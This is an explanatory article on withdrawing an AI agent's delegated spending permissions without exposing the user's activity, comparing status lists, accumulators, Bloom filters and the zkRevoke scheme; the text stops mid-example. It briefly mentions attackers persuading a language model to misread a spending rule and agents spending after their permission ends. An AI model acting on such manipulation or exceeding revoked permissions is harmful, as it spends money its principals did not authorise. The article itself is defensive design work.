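# Revoking an AI agent's permissions without watching everything it does: time-limited credential checks and the need for audit logs

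## Credentials, delegated permissions and the problem of withdrawing them

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal with little supervision, often by using websites and other software on someone's behalf. To book a flight or read a calendar, it needs permission, and the service it deals with needs a way to check that permission. One way is a digital credential, a signed statement of what the agent may do, for whom and until when. Any service can check the signature. Whoever granted the permission may later want to revoke it, or cancel it before it expires, perhaps because an employee has left or the agent has misbehaved. A service can only respect a revocation if it checks whether one has happened, and some kinds of check reveal to the person who granted the permission which services the agent has used.

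### Issuer, holder and verifier

Companies and government agencies hold most digital identities today. People either open a separate account with every service or use one account to log in to many. Krul and Ruj (2024), in *SoK*, a survey of the field, describe the drawbacks: a central custodian is a single point of failure when thieves target the data, and it may also be able to see how people use their identities. Self-sovereign identity is the proposed alternative. People keep their credentials in a software wallet, usually on their own device, and choose what to show, when and to whom. The name slightly overstates their independence, since the state, for example, must still sign a driver's licence.

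The arrangement has three roles. An issuer signs a credential and can revoke it. A holder keeps the credential and shows it. A verifier checks what the holder shows. For example, a university signs a degree certificate, the graduate stores it, and a prospective employer checks it without having to contact the university. The university signs with a private key, a number that only it has, and publishes a matching public key with which anyone can confirm that the university signed the certificate and nobody has altered it since. According to Krul and Ruj, this separation of issuer from service takes power away from the central custodian.

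After checking a credential's signature, the verifier must still decide whether the issuer has the authority to make the claim, since anyone can sign a file that looks like a driving licence. Sporny, Longley and colleagues (2025) also warn that a verifiable credential need not be true in *Verifiable Credentials Data Model v2.0*, the web's main standard for such credentials. Verification establishes that the statement is authentic and current, and the verifier then applies its own rules.

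The standard allows any suitable entity to take on a role, and one entity may have several. It also distinguishes the holder of a credential from its subject, the person or thing it describes. For example, a parent can hold a credential about a child, or a pet owner one about a pet. An AI agent, the person it acts for and the company that runs the machines are usually separate parties, so it is less obvious who holds which credential.

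A credential also differs from a presentation, which is what the holder sends to a verifier. The credential stays in the wallet, and the holder derives each presentation from it for one verifier and can leave things out. A driving licence contains a name, an address and a date of birth, but a bar needs to know only that the customer is an adult. The customer can prove that without giving the date of birth by using a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Such a presentation need not contain any of the original credential. The holder can derive hundreds of presentations from one credential, and the issuer sees none of them unless some step in the checking reports back.

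### How an agent gets its permissions

The crude way to let an agent buy a flight is to paste a credit card number into its instructions and ask it to stay within budget. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) advises against this, because the budget then depends on the model behaving reliably and on nobody tricking it. The paper proposes that the user authorise the agent at specific booking services, which store the card securely and enforce an explicit spending limit even if the agent gets confused.

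Their design extends two standards that much of the web already uses for logins. OAuth 2.0 lets a user give one application limited access to an account held elsewhere without sharing the password. For example, a user can let a calendar service read an itinerary from an airline. The calendar service gets an access token, a piece of data that the airline accepts in place of a login. OpenID Connect adds information about who the user is, which an OpenID provider such as Google vouches for.

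South and colleagues keep the user's ordinary ID token and add two more. An agent-ID token identifies the agent and can list its capabilities and known limitations. A delegation token, which the user signs, gives the agent its authority. It includes a reference to each of the other two tokens, such as a hash (a short digital fingerprint), so that a service can confirm that this user authorised this agent. It also sets out the scope of the permission and the conditions under which it stays valid, such as an expiry time or an address where the service can check for revocation. It can also include a web address for logging or audit. With these tokens, a service can tell that it is dealing with an agent, whose agent it is, and whether the agent may do what it requests.

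Ordinary software can check a scope such as "at most 400 euros per booking, at these airlines", but no merchant can enforce "spend sensibly on travel". South and colleagues accept that people will want to write vague rules like the latter, and suggest that a language model translate them into checkable ones for the user to review. They do not consider natural language reliable enough on its own, partly because an attacker can try to persuade a language model to misinterpret a rule, which would not work on a spending cap enforced by ordinary software.

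The same content fits into a verifiable credential, which then becomes a delegation credential stating what an agent may do, for whom and until when. Several later designs roughly follow this approach. Saavedra Martinez (2026), in *Interoperable Architecture for Digital Identity Delegation for AI Agents with Blockchain Integration*, puts the authority in a separate signed object, a delegation grant, and adds the delegate as a fourth role beside issuer, holder and verifier. In *Agent Authenticator* (2026), a person reads a plain-language version of the agent's draft mandate and signs it with a passkey, the kind of login key that a phone stores. Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the 'I' in AI?*, treat overspending a budget and acting after the permitted time as threats, so they want the delegation to bind the agent to a responsible human within a fixed period.

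The choice between a login token and a verifiable credential affects both privacy and revocation. An OpenID provider takes part in every login, so it can track an agent across all the services the agent uses. South and colleagues acknowledge this about their own proposal and call verifiable credentials inherently more private, since they don't require a single provider to take part in every exchange. But they point out that, as of early 2025, OpenID Connect had well-tested support for revoking and refreshing tokens, which verifiable credentials would need further work to match at scale.

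### Expiry, revocation and stopping the agent

People use "the permission has ended" for several different events, and the differences decide who learns what.

An issuer sets a credential's expiry date when signing it, and any verifier can check that date against a clock without contacting anyone. The Decentralized Identity Foundation's *An Analysis of Revocation Schemes for Verifiable Credentials*, a working draft from an industry body, describes revocation as nullifying a credential before its expiration. The issuer makes that decision after the credential is already in someone else's wallet and can no longer be edited, so the verifier has to learn of it some other way. The W3C standard therefore records the validity period as a pair of dates and provides a separate status entry that lets a verifier find out whether the issuer has since revoked the credential.

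*A Tutorial on the Interoperability of Self-sovereign Identities* (2022) explains that a revoked credential stays in the holder's wallet and that revocation takes effect through an extra check by the verifier. The credential's signature remains mathematically valid. In *OpenAgenet* (2026), a proposed infrastructure for networks of agents, a valid signature is likewise not enough for a new authorisation if the agent's credential has expired or a status record rules it out. *OpenAgenet* also provides for suspension, which an authorised party can later lift, and treats restoring a suspended credential as a different operation from issuing a new one. In all these designs, a service that skips the status check will go on accepting an agent whose credential has been revoked.

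*Agent Authenticator* counts the expiry of a mandate as a form of credential revocation, along with an administrator's decision and a break in the agent's action record. In each case the agent is refused access. Expiry differs in its effect on privacy, however, because checking a date requires no lookup and therefore leaks nothing.

One alternative is to make credentials so short-lived that nobody needs to revoke them. An employer with 1,000 agents could give each agent a new credential every day instead of one that lasts 90 days. This is probably the right choice in some settings, but the employer would have to sign 90,000 credentials over the 90 days, and each agent would depend on daily contact with the issuer. If the employer withdrew an agent's permission at noon, the agent could still spend until its current credential expired.

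Neither expiry nor revocation of a credential stops the agent. The agent runs on a host's machines, and the host may have no connection with the credential's issuer. After a revocation, the agent can still search the web, draft messages, use its other credentials and attempt payments that services refuse. Conversely, if the host shuts down the agent but nobody revokes the credential, anyone who has copied the credential and its secret keys can keep spending.

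In *Governance of Delegated Authority Problem Space Report*, an early draft for the same foundation, Bucci and Lu describe this in terms of capability and authority. Capability is what a system is technically able to do, and authority is its right to do it. Where nobody enforces the difference, software acts up to the limit of its capability. A human assistant who hears that the company card is cancelled will normally stop using it, but with software some component has to refuse the request. For purchases from outside companies, that component generally belongs to the seller. Bucci and Lu add that it should refuse whenever it cannot complete the check, for instance during a network outage. This is a sound security rule, but it means a merchant has to refuse a sale when someone else's server is down.

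### An employer, 1,000 staff and 90 days

Suppose an employer gives each of its 1,000 staff an assistant agent, which an outside provider hosts on its own machines. For 90 days, each agent may spend money at outside services on work travel, courses and medical appointments covered as an employee benefit. The employer is the deployer, the party that grants the permissions and can withdraw them. It signs a delegation credential for each agent, containing identifiers for the agent and the employee, the permitted kinds of purchase, a spending limit, the expiry date and whatever a service needs to check whether the credential has been revoked.

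Suppose an employee resigns on day 20. If the spending right ends only when it expires, the agent could keep spending the company's money for another 70 days. Or suppose the provider discovers a security flaw, and the employer wants all 1,000 spending rights cancelled by the evening. In both cases the employer itself must be able to cancel the rights, because it cannot rely on the goodwill of someone who has just quit, and it would be unwise to rely entirely on the host whose systems have the flaw.

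The employee has good reason not to show the employer every booking. Over a few weeks, the agent might book a physiotherapist, a psychiatrist, and a train to a city where a competitor is interviewing. The employer could work this out without seeing the bookings. If a psychiatric clinic asks the employer whether the agent's credential is still valid, the employer could infer the appointment from the question. One goal of the Decentralized Identity Foundation draft is therefore to prevent issuers from observing when and where revocation checks take place.

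Separate credentials for work and private life, which South and colleagues recommend for other reasons, would help with some of this, but not with the medical bookings. The employer pays for those, so the agent has to use the credential that the employer signed. An itemised invoice would also reveal the bookings to the employer, however strong the cryptography, so the example assumes that the employer receives only a total for each employee.

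*zkRevoke* (Manimaran, Raikwar and colleagues, 2026) describes a cryptographic scheme that might let the employer revoke the spending right without seeing what the agent does with it. The holder of a credential decides how long a verifier may keep checking its status, and the issuer learns nothing about the checks. The scheme was designed for people's credentials, such as passports and diplomas. In the paper's main example, Bob shows his employee ID to a company where he is applying for a job, and he does not want that company to monitor for months afterwards whether he still has his old job. Bob holds his own credential, shows it occasionally, and is protecting his own privacy. The assistant agent may use its credential many times a day, on a third party's machine, and the privacy at stake is the employee's. Because of these differences, using the scheme for AI agents is a new application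 that needs to be examined separately.

An employer that can revoke an agent's permissions without seeing its activity may be unable to find out afterwards what went wrong. Say an agent pays 3,000 euros for a non-refundable hotel stay that the employee insists nobody asked for. The employer has a total that looks too high, and the hotel has a credential presentation that passed every check. The host may have detailed records, but it also has a commercial interest in how the dispute is resolved. According to Bucci and Lu, an investigator without adequate records may know that an action occurred but be unable to determine whether it was consistent with the permission behind it. Some deployers will also have a legal duty to keep logs, even if their staff would prefer otherwise. But the agent handled the employee's medical appointments under the same credential, so a record complete enough to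 settle the dispute could also expose the appointments.

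## What ordinary revocation checks reveal, and to whom

To find out whether the employer has revoked an agent's credential, a clinic needs fresh information that originates with the employer. Existing methods deliver it by different routes, which determine what the employer learns about the clinic and what the clinic can later learn about the employee.

### Asking the issuer

The most direct way for a service to check whether a credential has been revoked is to ask a server that tracks its status. With the Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP), a 1999 protocol for the certificates that identify websites, a verifier sends the credential's identifier to a status server and receives a signed answer. With OAuth token introspection, the service asks an access token's issuer whether the token is still active. The holder doesn't have to do anything, and the answer is about as current as the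 issuer's records.

The loss of privacy is severe, though. For every booking, the employer's server receives the agent's identifier from the service's network address at a known time. The service can also repeat the check for as long as it keeps the identifier, although every repeat would appear in the employer's logs.

With stapling, the holder fetches a signed, time-stamped statement of the credential's status and attaches it to the presentation, so the verifier need not contact the issuer. The issuer then learns which credential its holder is presenting and when, but not to whom, according to *Choosing a Credential Status Strategy* from the European Blockchain Services Infrastructure (EBSI), a public network for digital credentials backed by the European Commission. An agent could hide when it uses its credential by fetching a new statement every hour, whether or not it meant to spend.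 The employer would then see 24 requests a day from each of its 1,000 agents and learn only that they were running.

Two forms of stapling differ in whether the verifier can check a credential again later, as Germenia, Manfredi and colleagues show in *Comparison of Credential Status Mechanisms for the Digital Wallet Ecosystem*. With OCSP, a verifier that has seen the credential can still query the status server. With OAuth Status Assertions, a newer proposal, only the holder can obtain a status statement, so the verifier cannot check the credential on its own after the statement expires. This restriction was meant to stop verifiers from monitoring people. *OAuth Status Assertions* (2024), a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets many internet standards, warns that repeated checks of a published status list could infringe a person's right to privacy.

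### Published lists and herd privacy

A status list is a single file that covers many credentials. Each credential contains the list's address and the credential's position in the list. To check a credential, the verifier downloads the whole file, confirms the issuer's signature on it and reads the bit at that position, which is 0 if the credential is valid and 1 if it has been revoked. The issuer can see that somebody fetched the file but not which bit they read.

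Status lists have two main formats. *Bitstring Status List v1.0* (Longley, Sporny and Steele, 2025), from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), requires at least 131,072 entries, and verifying software rejects a shorter list unless the industry or network concerned has agreed on another minimum. At one bit each, the entries take up 16 kilobytes, which compress to a few hundred bytes when the issuer has revoked only a handful of credentials. *Token Status List (TSL)* (Looker, Bastian and Bormann, 2026) describes a very similar format for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF). Germenia and colleagues reviewed an earlier draft of it and found that it relied on large lists for privacy without explaining how to achieve them.

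The protection a large list gives is called herd privacy. Suppose 100,000 people have credentials on one list and a clinic downloads it. The issuer knows the clinic is probably dealing with one of them, but if it knows nothing else, each person has a 1 in 100,000 chance of being the patient.

The odds are much worse for the employer's agents. Only 1,000 of the list's 131,072 positions belong to agents, and the employer knows which ones because it assigned them. The other 130,072 may keep outsiders from counting the staff, but they don't make an agent harder for the employer to identify. The chance is therefore 1 in 1,000. If the clinic serves one town and 12 employees live there, it is 1 in 12, and a manager who knows that one of the 12 has been unwell may be able to guess who it is. Longley and colleagues warn about both small populations and geographic clues. The Decentralized Identity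 Foundation's draft gives 100,000 credentials as an example of a sufficiently large group, a hundred times as many as this employer has.

The herd can also shrink over time if credentials on the same list expire at very different times. Sporny agreed with a correspondent about this in a June 2025 message to a W3C mailing list, and acknowledged that the standard did not cover it. If 950 of the 1,000 agents had credentials for a 30-day project and the other 50 had them for 90 days, then from day 31 a download would point to one of 50 people.

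An issuer that wants to track its holders can defeat the scheme by giving every credential its own list. Each list can still have 131,072 positions and pass the length check, with only one in use. Looker and colleagues note that verifiers that handle many credentials could spot this by comparing the number of lists with the number of credentials. A small clinic that sees two agents a year would have too few credentials to compare. Longley and colleagues suggest that software serving many holders could also detect it. The host of the employer's agents is well placed to do so because it has all 1,000 credentials and can see whether they share a list.

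Hiding the download probably helps more than enlarging the group of credentials that share a list. If the clinic fetches the list every morning and keeps a copy, the request no longer coincides with an appointment. The issuer can also let an independent content delivery network distribute the file, or the verifier can fetch it through a relay that hides the verifier's address. EBSI's network acts as such a relay, so the issuer learns only that somebody has shared a credential from the list. These measures would protect even a small group, as long as the relay does not pass its records to the employer.

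### How a service can keep watching

Hiding the download from the employer doesn't stop a service that has learned an agent's index from continuing to use it. Suppose a hotel accepts an agent's credential on day 3. To check it, the hotel needs the list's address and the agent's index, say 40,213, and the format doesn't require it to delete them afterwards. It can download the list every day and read bit 40,213. If the employee resigns on day 20 and the employer revokes the credential, the bit changes to 1. The hotel can then infer that something has happened to the employee's position, although the agent has not contacted it for 17 days. The agent cannot detect these downloads because it takes no part in them. The employer sees only requests for a file that the hotel would also need for any other guest's agent.

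Some verifiers have a good reason to check a credential repeatedly. A bank may have to confirm regularly that a customer's identity documents are still valid, and Looker and colleagues accept that repeated checks may be an intended feature there. They contrast this with a verifier that secretly monitors an employee's credential for suspension, though the list works the same way in both cases.

The remedy in both standards is to reissue the credential with a new index. Longley and colleagues give three months as an example of a suitable interval, but the agents' credentials last only 90 days, so they would expire at about the time the first reissue was due. With weekly reissue, the employer would sign about 13,000 credentials over the 90 days. It would routinely revoke the old indexes, so a hotel still watching one would learn little from seeing it revoked. Some issuers may also serve past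 versions of their lists, which would let a verifier reconstruct a credential's history for periods when the verifier was not watching. Looker and colleagues recommend against offering this without a strong reason.

The address and index together also identify the credential uniquely. A hotel and a clinic that compared their records could tell that they had dealt with the same agent, even if the agent had shown them nothing else in common. Looker and colleagues therefore recommend batches of single-use credentials, each with its own index. At five purchases a day, each agent would need 450 credentials for the 90 days, and the employer's 450,000 entries would fill most of four minimum-size lists. If revoking an agent changes all 450 of its entries to 1 in the same update, services that kept the old indexes can still work out that they belong to the same agent.

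Outsiders can download the lists too. Hoops, Gebele and Matthes (2025) point out in *CRSet* that a company that issues employee IDs with an ordinary status list effectively reveals in real time when somebody leaves. Looker and colleagues recommend adding decoy entries to obscure the totals. Longley and colleagues are more cautious, because decoys are easy to discount unless they behave like real credentials, and that behavior is hard to simulate.

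Bitstring Status List has been a W3C Recommendation, the consortium's full endorsement, since 15 May 2025. The IETF's steering group approved its counterpart, *Token Status List (TSL)* (2026), on 4 June 2026, according to that document's history. In early November 2026 it was still with the publication editors and was not yet a published standard.

### Renewing the credential instead

Once a short-lived credential expires, the service can learn nothing more from it. The Decentralized Identity Foundation's draft rates short-lived credentials highly for privacy because no revocation checks take place, but EBSI warns that the issuer learns which credential the holder is presenting and when. Both can be right, because what the issuer learns depends on when the holder collects the new credential. If an agent renews every morning, the employer learns almost nothing. If it renews just before each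 purchase, the employer learns of every purchase, though not who the seller is.

In an earlier revocation scheme from IOTA, a blockchain project, verifiers saw a credential's index and could monitor it. The newer scheme, *Revocation Timeframe 2024*, hides the index and puts a signed start and end time in the credential instead. The verifier checks only that the current time falls between the two. In the specification's example, the window runs from 08:00 to 08:05. If the issuer revokes the credential at 08:01, the verifier will keep accepting it until 08:05. The holder then has to return to the issuer for a new signature, which the issuer can refuse.

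With five-minute windows, an agent that kept its credential current throughout the 90 days would need 25,920 signatures, and the employer would have to produce nearly 26 million for all its agents. IOTA notes that the holder needs a renewal only when it wants to present the credential and the old window has closed. Renewing only then greatly reduces the work, but each renewal reveals to the employer that an agent is about to spend. The issuer also sets the length of the window, so an employee could not give one service a shorter window than another.

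### Accumulators and the witness-update problem

A cryptographic accumulator compresses a set of credentials into a single published value. Each holder has a witness, a number that proves its credential is in the set. IRMA, a wallet system now called Yivi, and AnonCreds, a credential format from the open-source project Hyperledger, combine accumulators with zero-knowledge proofs. The holder proves that it has a valid witness for some credential in the set without revealing which one.

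In an RSA-based accumulator, the issuer gives each credential its own prime number and raises a public base g to the product of all the primes. If three agents have the primes 3, 5 and 7, the accumulator is g¹⁰⁵, because 3 × 5 × 7 = 105. The witness for the agent with prime 3 is g³⁵, which leaves out only that prime. Cubing the witness gives g¹⁰⁵, the published value, so the agent must be in the set. Real systems use much larger primes and keep only the remainder after dividing by a huge number, so nobody can read the exponents off the result.

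When the employer revokes agent 7, it publishes a new accumulator, g¹⁵. Agent 3 is still authorized, but its old witness cubed gives g¹⁰⁵, which no longer matches. It needs the new witness g⁵, which it can calculate from its old witness, the new accumulator and the number 7. Agent 7 would need the seventh root of g¹⁵, which is infeasible to compute without the issuer's secret.

The witness-update problem is that when the issuer removes one credential, all the other holders have to update their witnesses. In some designs, adding a credential also forces an update. The problem also prevents a holder from handing over proofs for future dates. Next week's accumulator depends on revocations that haven't happened yet, so agent 3 cannot calculate next week's witness today. It could guess that the employer will revoke nobody, but a single resignation among 1,000 staff would make the proof useless.

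This partly helps privacy, because once the issuer updates the accumulator, a hotel with an old proof cannot tell whether the credential is still valid. But a training company that bills monthly and has good reason to check each time must ask the agent for a new proof, and the agent must be available to provide it. Manimaran and colleagues point out that the issuer's update schedule determines how long a proof stays useful, and the holder cannot control this. For this reason, their scheme, zkRevoke, avoids accumulators.

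The privacy depends on the zero-knowledge proof. In EVOKE, an accumulator design for small connected devices, holders give verifiers the witness itself. Manimaran and colleagues point out that the verifier can then update the witness without the holder's involvement and monitor the credential indefinitely.

What the issuer learns depends on where it keeps the supporting files. Verifiers and holders can read files on a public blockchain without contacting the issuer. But AnonCreds needs a large file of numbers, one for each credential, and Hoops and colleagues say this file is usually on the issuer's own web server, where the issuer can track access. AnonCreds also publishes which entries the issuer has revoked, so outsiders can count revocations much as they can with a status list.

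An accumulator also does not guarantee that two services cannot link their records. The Decentralized Identity Foundation's draft says accumulators provide strong unlinkability, but adds that the signature on the credential must be unlinkable too. Germenia and colleagues found that presentations of the same credential could still be linked through a fixed value inside it.

Accumulators also generate more network traffic. For a million users with 5 per cent of credentials revoked, the foundation's illustrative figures are 15 megabytes a day for an RSA accumulator and 8 kilobytes for a bitstring. Looker and colleagues wrote in 2026 that accumulators still had scalability problems and no agreed standard. With 1,000 agents, the traffic would hardly matter. The lack of a standard is probably the greater obstacle for this employer, because its agents deal with many unrelated sellers.

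In *Non-Revocation Token*, a draft for the same foundation, Whitehead and Richter try to reduce the burden on the verifier. The issuer divides its credentials into blocks of, say, 1,024 and signs an accumulator for each block together with a timestamp. The holder downloads the current data for all the blocks, at most about 153 kilobytes for a million credentials, and extracts the signed token for its own block. It then sends the verifier a proof, about 368 bytes long, that the credential was valid at that timestamp, without identifying the credential. The verifier doesn't need the block data, and decides how old a timestamp it will accept.

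On a 2017 laptop, extracting the token took up to half a second, preparing a proof took 5 milliseconds, and verifying it took 12. The employer's 1,000 agents would all fit into one block and download the same data, so the employer would learn little from the requests. In their unfinished draft, Whitehead and Richter have yet to settle whether the issuer should sign an expiry time for the proof, and whether the holder could prove that its timestamp is recent enough without revealing the exact time.

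### Bloom filters

A Bloom filter stores a set as a row of bits that all start at 0. To add an item, the software hashes it to get a position in the row and sets that bit to 1. To test an item, it hashes the item and checks the bit at the resulting position. If the bit is 0, the item is definitely not in the set, but if it is 1, the item is only probably in the set, since another item may have hashed to the same position. A Bloom-filter cascade removes such false positives by adding a second filter for the first one's false positives, a third for the second's, and so on until none are left. This works because the issuer knows in advance every credential that a verifier might legitimately test.

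CRSet, by Hoops and colleagues, uses such cascades mainly to hide how many credentials an issuer has issued and revoked. The issuer pads the cascade to disguise the numbers, which would stop a competitor from counting the employer's departures. The issuer then publishes the cascade on the Ethereum blockchain in a blob, a 128-kilobyte attachment that the network keeps only temporarily. One blob covers about 170,000 credentials. Verifiers download it from the network and check it locally, so the issuer doesn't see them, and the holder needs no new software. But each credential has a fixed revocation identifier, which the verifier must know to run the test. A hotel that kept a guest's identifier could test it against every later blob and notice when that guest left the employer.

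*UPPR* (Rometsch, Lehwalder and colleagues, 2025) also addresses this. It too publishes a Bloom-filter cascade on a blockchain, but fills it with tokens from a verifiable random function. The function's outputs look random to everyone else, but the owner of the secret key can prove that a particular output is correct. With each presentation, the holder proves that its credential has not been revoked, using the function's own proof for single-use credentials and a zero-knowledge proof for reusable anonymous ones. According to the paper, verifiers cannot track the credential's status afterwards and holders can stay offline.

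Each refresh costs the issuer 0.00002 to 0.00005 US dollars per credential. Hourly refreshes for 1,000 agents over 90 days would cost roughly 43 to 108 dollars, though a small issuer might pay more per credential if publishing carries a fixed fee. Verification is free unless it happens on the blockchain, where each check costs 0.56 to 0.84 dollars, which is far too much for an agent that buys train tickets.

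### EBSI's Dynamic Status List

EBSI had already tried to stop verifiers from watching credentials, with a method that needs no zero-knowledge proofs. In its Dynamic Status List, the issuer gives each holder a secret. Issuer and holder can both calculate the same token from the secret and the current time, much as a phone app calculates six-digit login codes. In each epoch, the issuer publishes hashes of the tokens for all credentials that are still valid. The holder gives the verifier the current token, and the verifier checks whether its hash is in the list. If the issuer has revoked the credential, the hash is missing.

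In the next epoch, the list contains new hashes, and the old token matches none of them. In EBSI's 2023 format, a token lasts one hour by default. A hotel checking again the next day would have to ask the agent for another token, and the agent could refuse. The holder's secret never needs updating, unlike an accumulator witness. Two services that received the same token within an epoch could still link their records, as Germenia and colleagues note.

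Manimaran and colleagues report a confirmed security flaw in the protocol that lets verifiers accept fake tokens. They write that fixing it would require significant changes. They do not describe the attack, and they hid their reference for it to keep peer review anonymous. They also do not say whether the flaw comes from the Bloom filter that EBSI's 2023 format uses to store the hashes. This filter will occasionally report a match for a token that the issuer never calculated. Because the list contains valid credentials, a false match lets in an agent that may have no permission, rather than turning away a legitimate one as it would with a list of revoked credentials.

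EBSI set out to prevent long-term monitoring, and one of its overviews still presents the Dynamic Status List as a way to limit how long a credential's status stays visible. But its current technical reference, *Credential Status VCs*, supports only Bitstring Status List and acknowledges that this format cannot set such a limit, so long-term monitoring remains possible.

### Choosing a method

For the employer's 1,000 agents, a Bitstring Status List that services fetch through an independent relay is the easiest option to deploy, because it is a finished standard and requires nothing from the agents. The employer also doesn't see which clinic is checking. But every service that has seen a credential can keep checking whether it has been revoked until it expires. The methods below can prevent that, but they require the agents to supply fresh evidence at each check. This is less of a burden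 for an agent on a permanently connected server than for a person with a phone, so methods that look impractical for ordinary wallets may be worth considering for agents.

| Method | What the issuer learns | How long the verifier can follow the status | What the holder must do | Standing in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OCSP query or OAuth introspection | Which credential, which service and when | As long as it keeps the identifier | Nothing | Published standards |
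| OCSP stapling | Which credential and roughly when, but not where | As long as it keeps the identifier, by asking the server directly | Fetch and attach a signed statement | Published standard |
| OAuth Status Assertions | Which credential and roughly when, but not where | Until the statement expires | Fetch and attach a signed statement | Draft |
| Status list | Which service downloads the list, unless a relay hides it | Until the credential expires or gets a new index | Nothing | W3C format: Recommendation. IETF format: approved, awaiting publication |
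| Short-lived credential or IOTA Revocation Timeframe | When the holder renews; on-demand renewal reveals when it is active | Until the credential or window expires | Return to the issuer for renewal | IOTA's own specification, with software in alpha |
| Accumulator with zero-knowledge proof | Nothing if the files are on a public ledger; otherwise who downloads them | Until the next accumulator update | Update the witness and make a new proof | Available in IRMA and AnonCreds; no common standard |
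| Non-revocation token | That a holder downloaded the common data | Only at the timestamp in the proof | Download the data and make a proof | Draft |
| CRSet | Nothing about individual checks | As long as the credential lasts | Nothing | Research prototype |
| UPPR | Nothing about individual checks | No tracking after the presentation | Make a proof; can be offline | Research prototype |
| Dynamic Status List | Which service downloads the list, unless a relay hides it | One epoch per token | Calculate a new token each epoch | Unsafe: verifiers can accept fake tokens |

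## How a holder limits a revocation check to a chosen period

Some of the methods above stop a service from following a credential's status indefinitely, but the issuer decides when the service has to stop by setting how often an accumulator is updated or how long a time window lasts. zkRevoke leaves that choice to the holder. *zkToken* (Manimaran, Raikwar and colleagues, September 2025) described a first version. Manimaran and colleagues published the current version in 2026 in *Proceedings on Privacy Enhancing Technologies*, whose reviewers reproduced the paper's results with the accompanying software.

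### Four requirements

In the paper's example of Bob's job application, the company he is applying to has a fair reason to check for a few weeks that his employee ID is still valid. The core requirement is untraceability, which means that after the verification period ends, the company must not be able to learn whether Bob's employer has revoked the ID.

Manimaran and colleagues add three requirements to make this practical. Bob must be able to set the period separately for each presentation, so that one company gets a week and another two months from the same credential. He must only have to share the presentation once, after which the company can check every day without contacting him, even if his phone is off. And verification must be unobservable, which means the employer does not learn who Bob is, which company is checking, or even that somebody is checking one of its credentials. In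 the first version, they distinguish this from the older "phone-home" problem, which arises only when a verifier contacts the issuer directly.

Earlier systems met some of these requirements. IRMA and AnonCreds do not allow one-time sharing because of the witness-update problem. In a 2024 design by Athanasia Papathanasiou and George Polyzos, the holder shares an identifier once, but the issuer runs the table where verifiers look it up. *Towards Privacy-Preserving Revocation of Verifiable Credentials with Time-Flexibility* (Buccafurri and Licciardi, 2025) sets out requirements that overlap with zkRevoke's. Manimaran and colleagues describe that work as less formal and its solution as still under development.

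In the talk *Privacy-preserving Digital Identity Management*, Vitenberg, one of zkRevoke's designers, rejects the simpler approach of having Bob send the company a fresh short-lived key every day, because it does not scale and would require Bob's device to be always online. But if Bob shares only once, the company has to get fresh information from a public registry, perhaps every day, so its visits to the registry must not reveal anything either.

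### Tokens that last for one epoch

The issuer gives each credential a secret random number, the seed, and the holder receives it with the credential. Everyone divides time into numbered epochs, which might each last an hour or a day. Hashing the seed together with an epoch's number gives the credential's token for that epoch:

token = H(seed, epoch)

Anyone who knows the seed can calculate the token for any epoch, past or future. Someone who has only the token for day 9 cannot work out the seed from it, so they cannot calculate the token for day 10.

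At the start of each epoch, the issuer publishes the tokens of all the credentials it has revoked. To check Bob's ID, the company looks for his current token in this blacklist. EBSI's Dynamic Status List listed the valid credentials instead. A blacklist is usually much shorter, since issuers revoke few of the credentials they sign; Manimaran and colleagues cite a revocation rate of 1 per cent for website certificates. Unlike an accumulator, a blacklist also lets Bob hand over evidence for future dates, because his token for next week depends only on his seed and the date.

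Any number that Bob makes up will be missing from the blacklist, so if his ID had been revoked, he could send the company a random number and pass the check. He therefore has to use a zero-knowledge proof to show, without revealing the seed, that each token comes from the seed in a credential that the issuer signed.

### From setup to verification

Manimaran and colleagues define six procedures. In setup, the issuer records a starting time, fixes the length of an epoch and creates a key pair for signing. It also generates the parameters that holders and verifiers need for the zero-knowledge proofs, which use a system called Groth16. It starts two empty lists, a private one for the seeds of revoked credentials and a public one for their tokens. The issuer puts everything verifiers need into the registry, which in the paper is a blockchain.

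To issue a credential, the issuer draws a random seed, chooses an expiry date and signs a hash of the seed, the claims and the expiry date. Signing a short hash instead of the full data reduces the computation needed for the later proofs. The holder receives the credential and the proof parameters.

To revoke a credential, the issuer adds its seed to a private list. The revocation takes effect only at the next refresh, when a new epoch begins. The issuer then drops the seeds of expired credentials, hashes each remaining seed with the new epoch number and publishes the resulting tokens in place of the old ones.

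The issuer has to refresh the list every epoch, even if it has revoked no new credentials. If it missed an epoch, the registry would still hold the previous epoch's tokens, none of which match the current ones, and every revoked credential would pass. A verifier should therefore reject any list that is not from the current epoch. The published verification algorithm does not include this check, although a blockchain's timestamps would make it easy to add.

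Presentation begins with a challenge, a random number that the verifier sends to the holder. The holder draws another random number, called a nonce, and hashes the two together to get a value h. For a verification period of m epochs, the holder then calculates m tokens, beginning with the current epoch's, and makes a proof for each. Each proof establishes that:

1. the issuer's signature on the hash of the seed, claims and expiry date is valid;
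2. H(seed, epoch) = token;
3. H(challenge, nonce) = h.

The seed, the signature and the nonce stay hidden. The verifier sees the issuer's public key, the claims (or their hash), the expiry date, the epoch, the token, the challenge and h. The signature ties the token to a real credential with those claims, and the token equation stops the holder from inventing a token. The challenge stops the company from reusing Bob's presentation to impersonate him elsewhere, because another service would have sent a different challenge.

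The challenge in the paper is only a random number, so it does not seem to stop a live relay. A dishonest company could approach another service in Bob's name, pass that service's challenge to Bob as if it were its own, and forward his answer. To prevent this, the challenge would have to name the service that issued it, and Bob's wallet would have to check the name.

To verify a presentation, the company first checks all m proofs, including those for future epochs, and rejects the whole presentation if any is malformed. It needs to do this only once. Each time it wants to know the credential's status, it checks that the presentation covers the current epoch and that the credential has not expired, and then that the current token is not in the blacklist. It rejects the presentation if any of these checks fails. The paper's pseudocode joins the period and expiry checks with "and", which read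 literally would reject only a presentation that failed both, but the paper's text makes clear that failing either is enough.

The scheme lets Bob choose the verification period, but Manimaran and colleagues describe the holder and verifier agreeing on it before the presentation. A company could insist on two months and refuse anyone who offers only one week. The cryptography prevents the company from checking beyond the period Bob agreed to, but it does not help him negotiate a shorter one.

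With a small change to the algorithms, a holder can supply tokens only for chosen epochs, even if they are not consecutive. A training company that bills on days 1, 31 and 61 could receive three tokens and learn nothing about the days in between.

### One credential over 27 days

Suppose Bob's ID is valid for a year and epochs last a day. He presents it on day 1 with a verification period of 26 days, so the company receives his tokens for days 1 to 26. His employer revokes the ID at noon on day 10.

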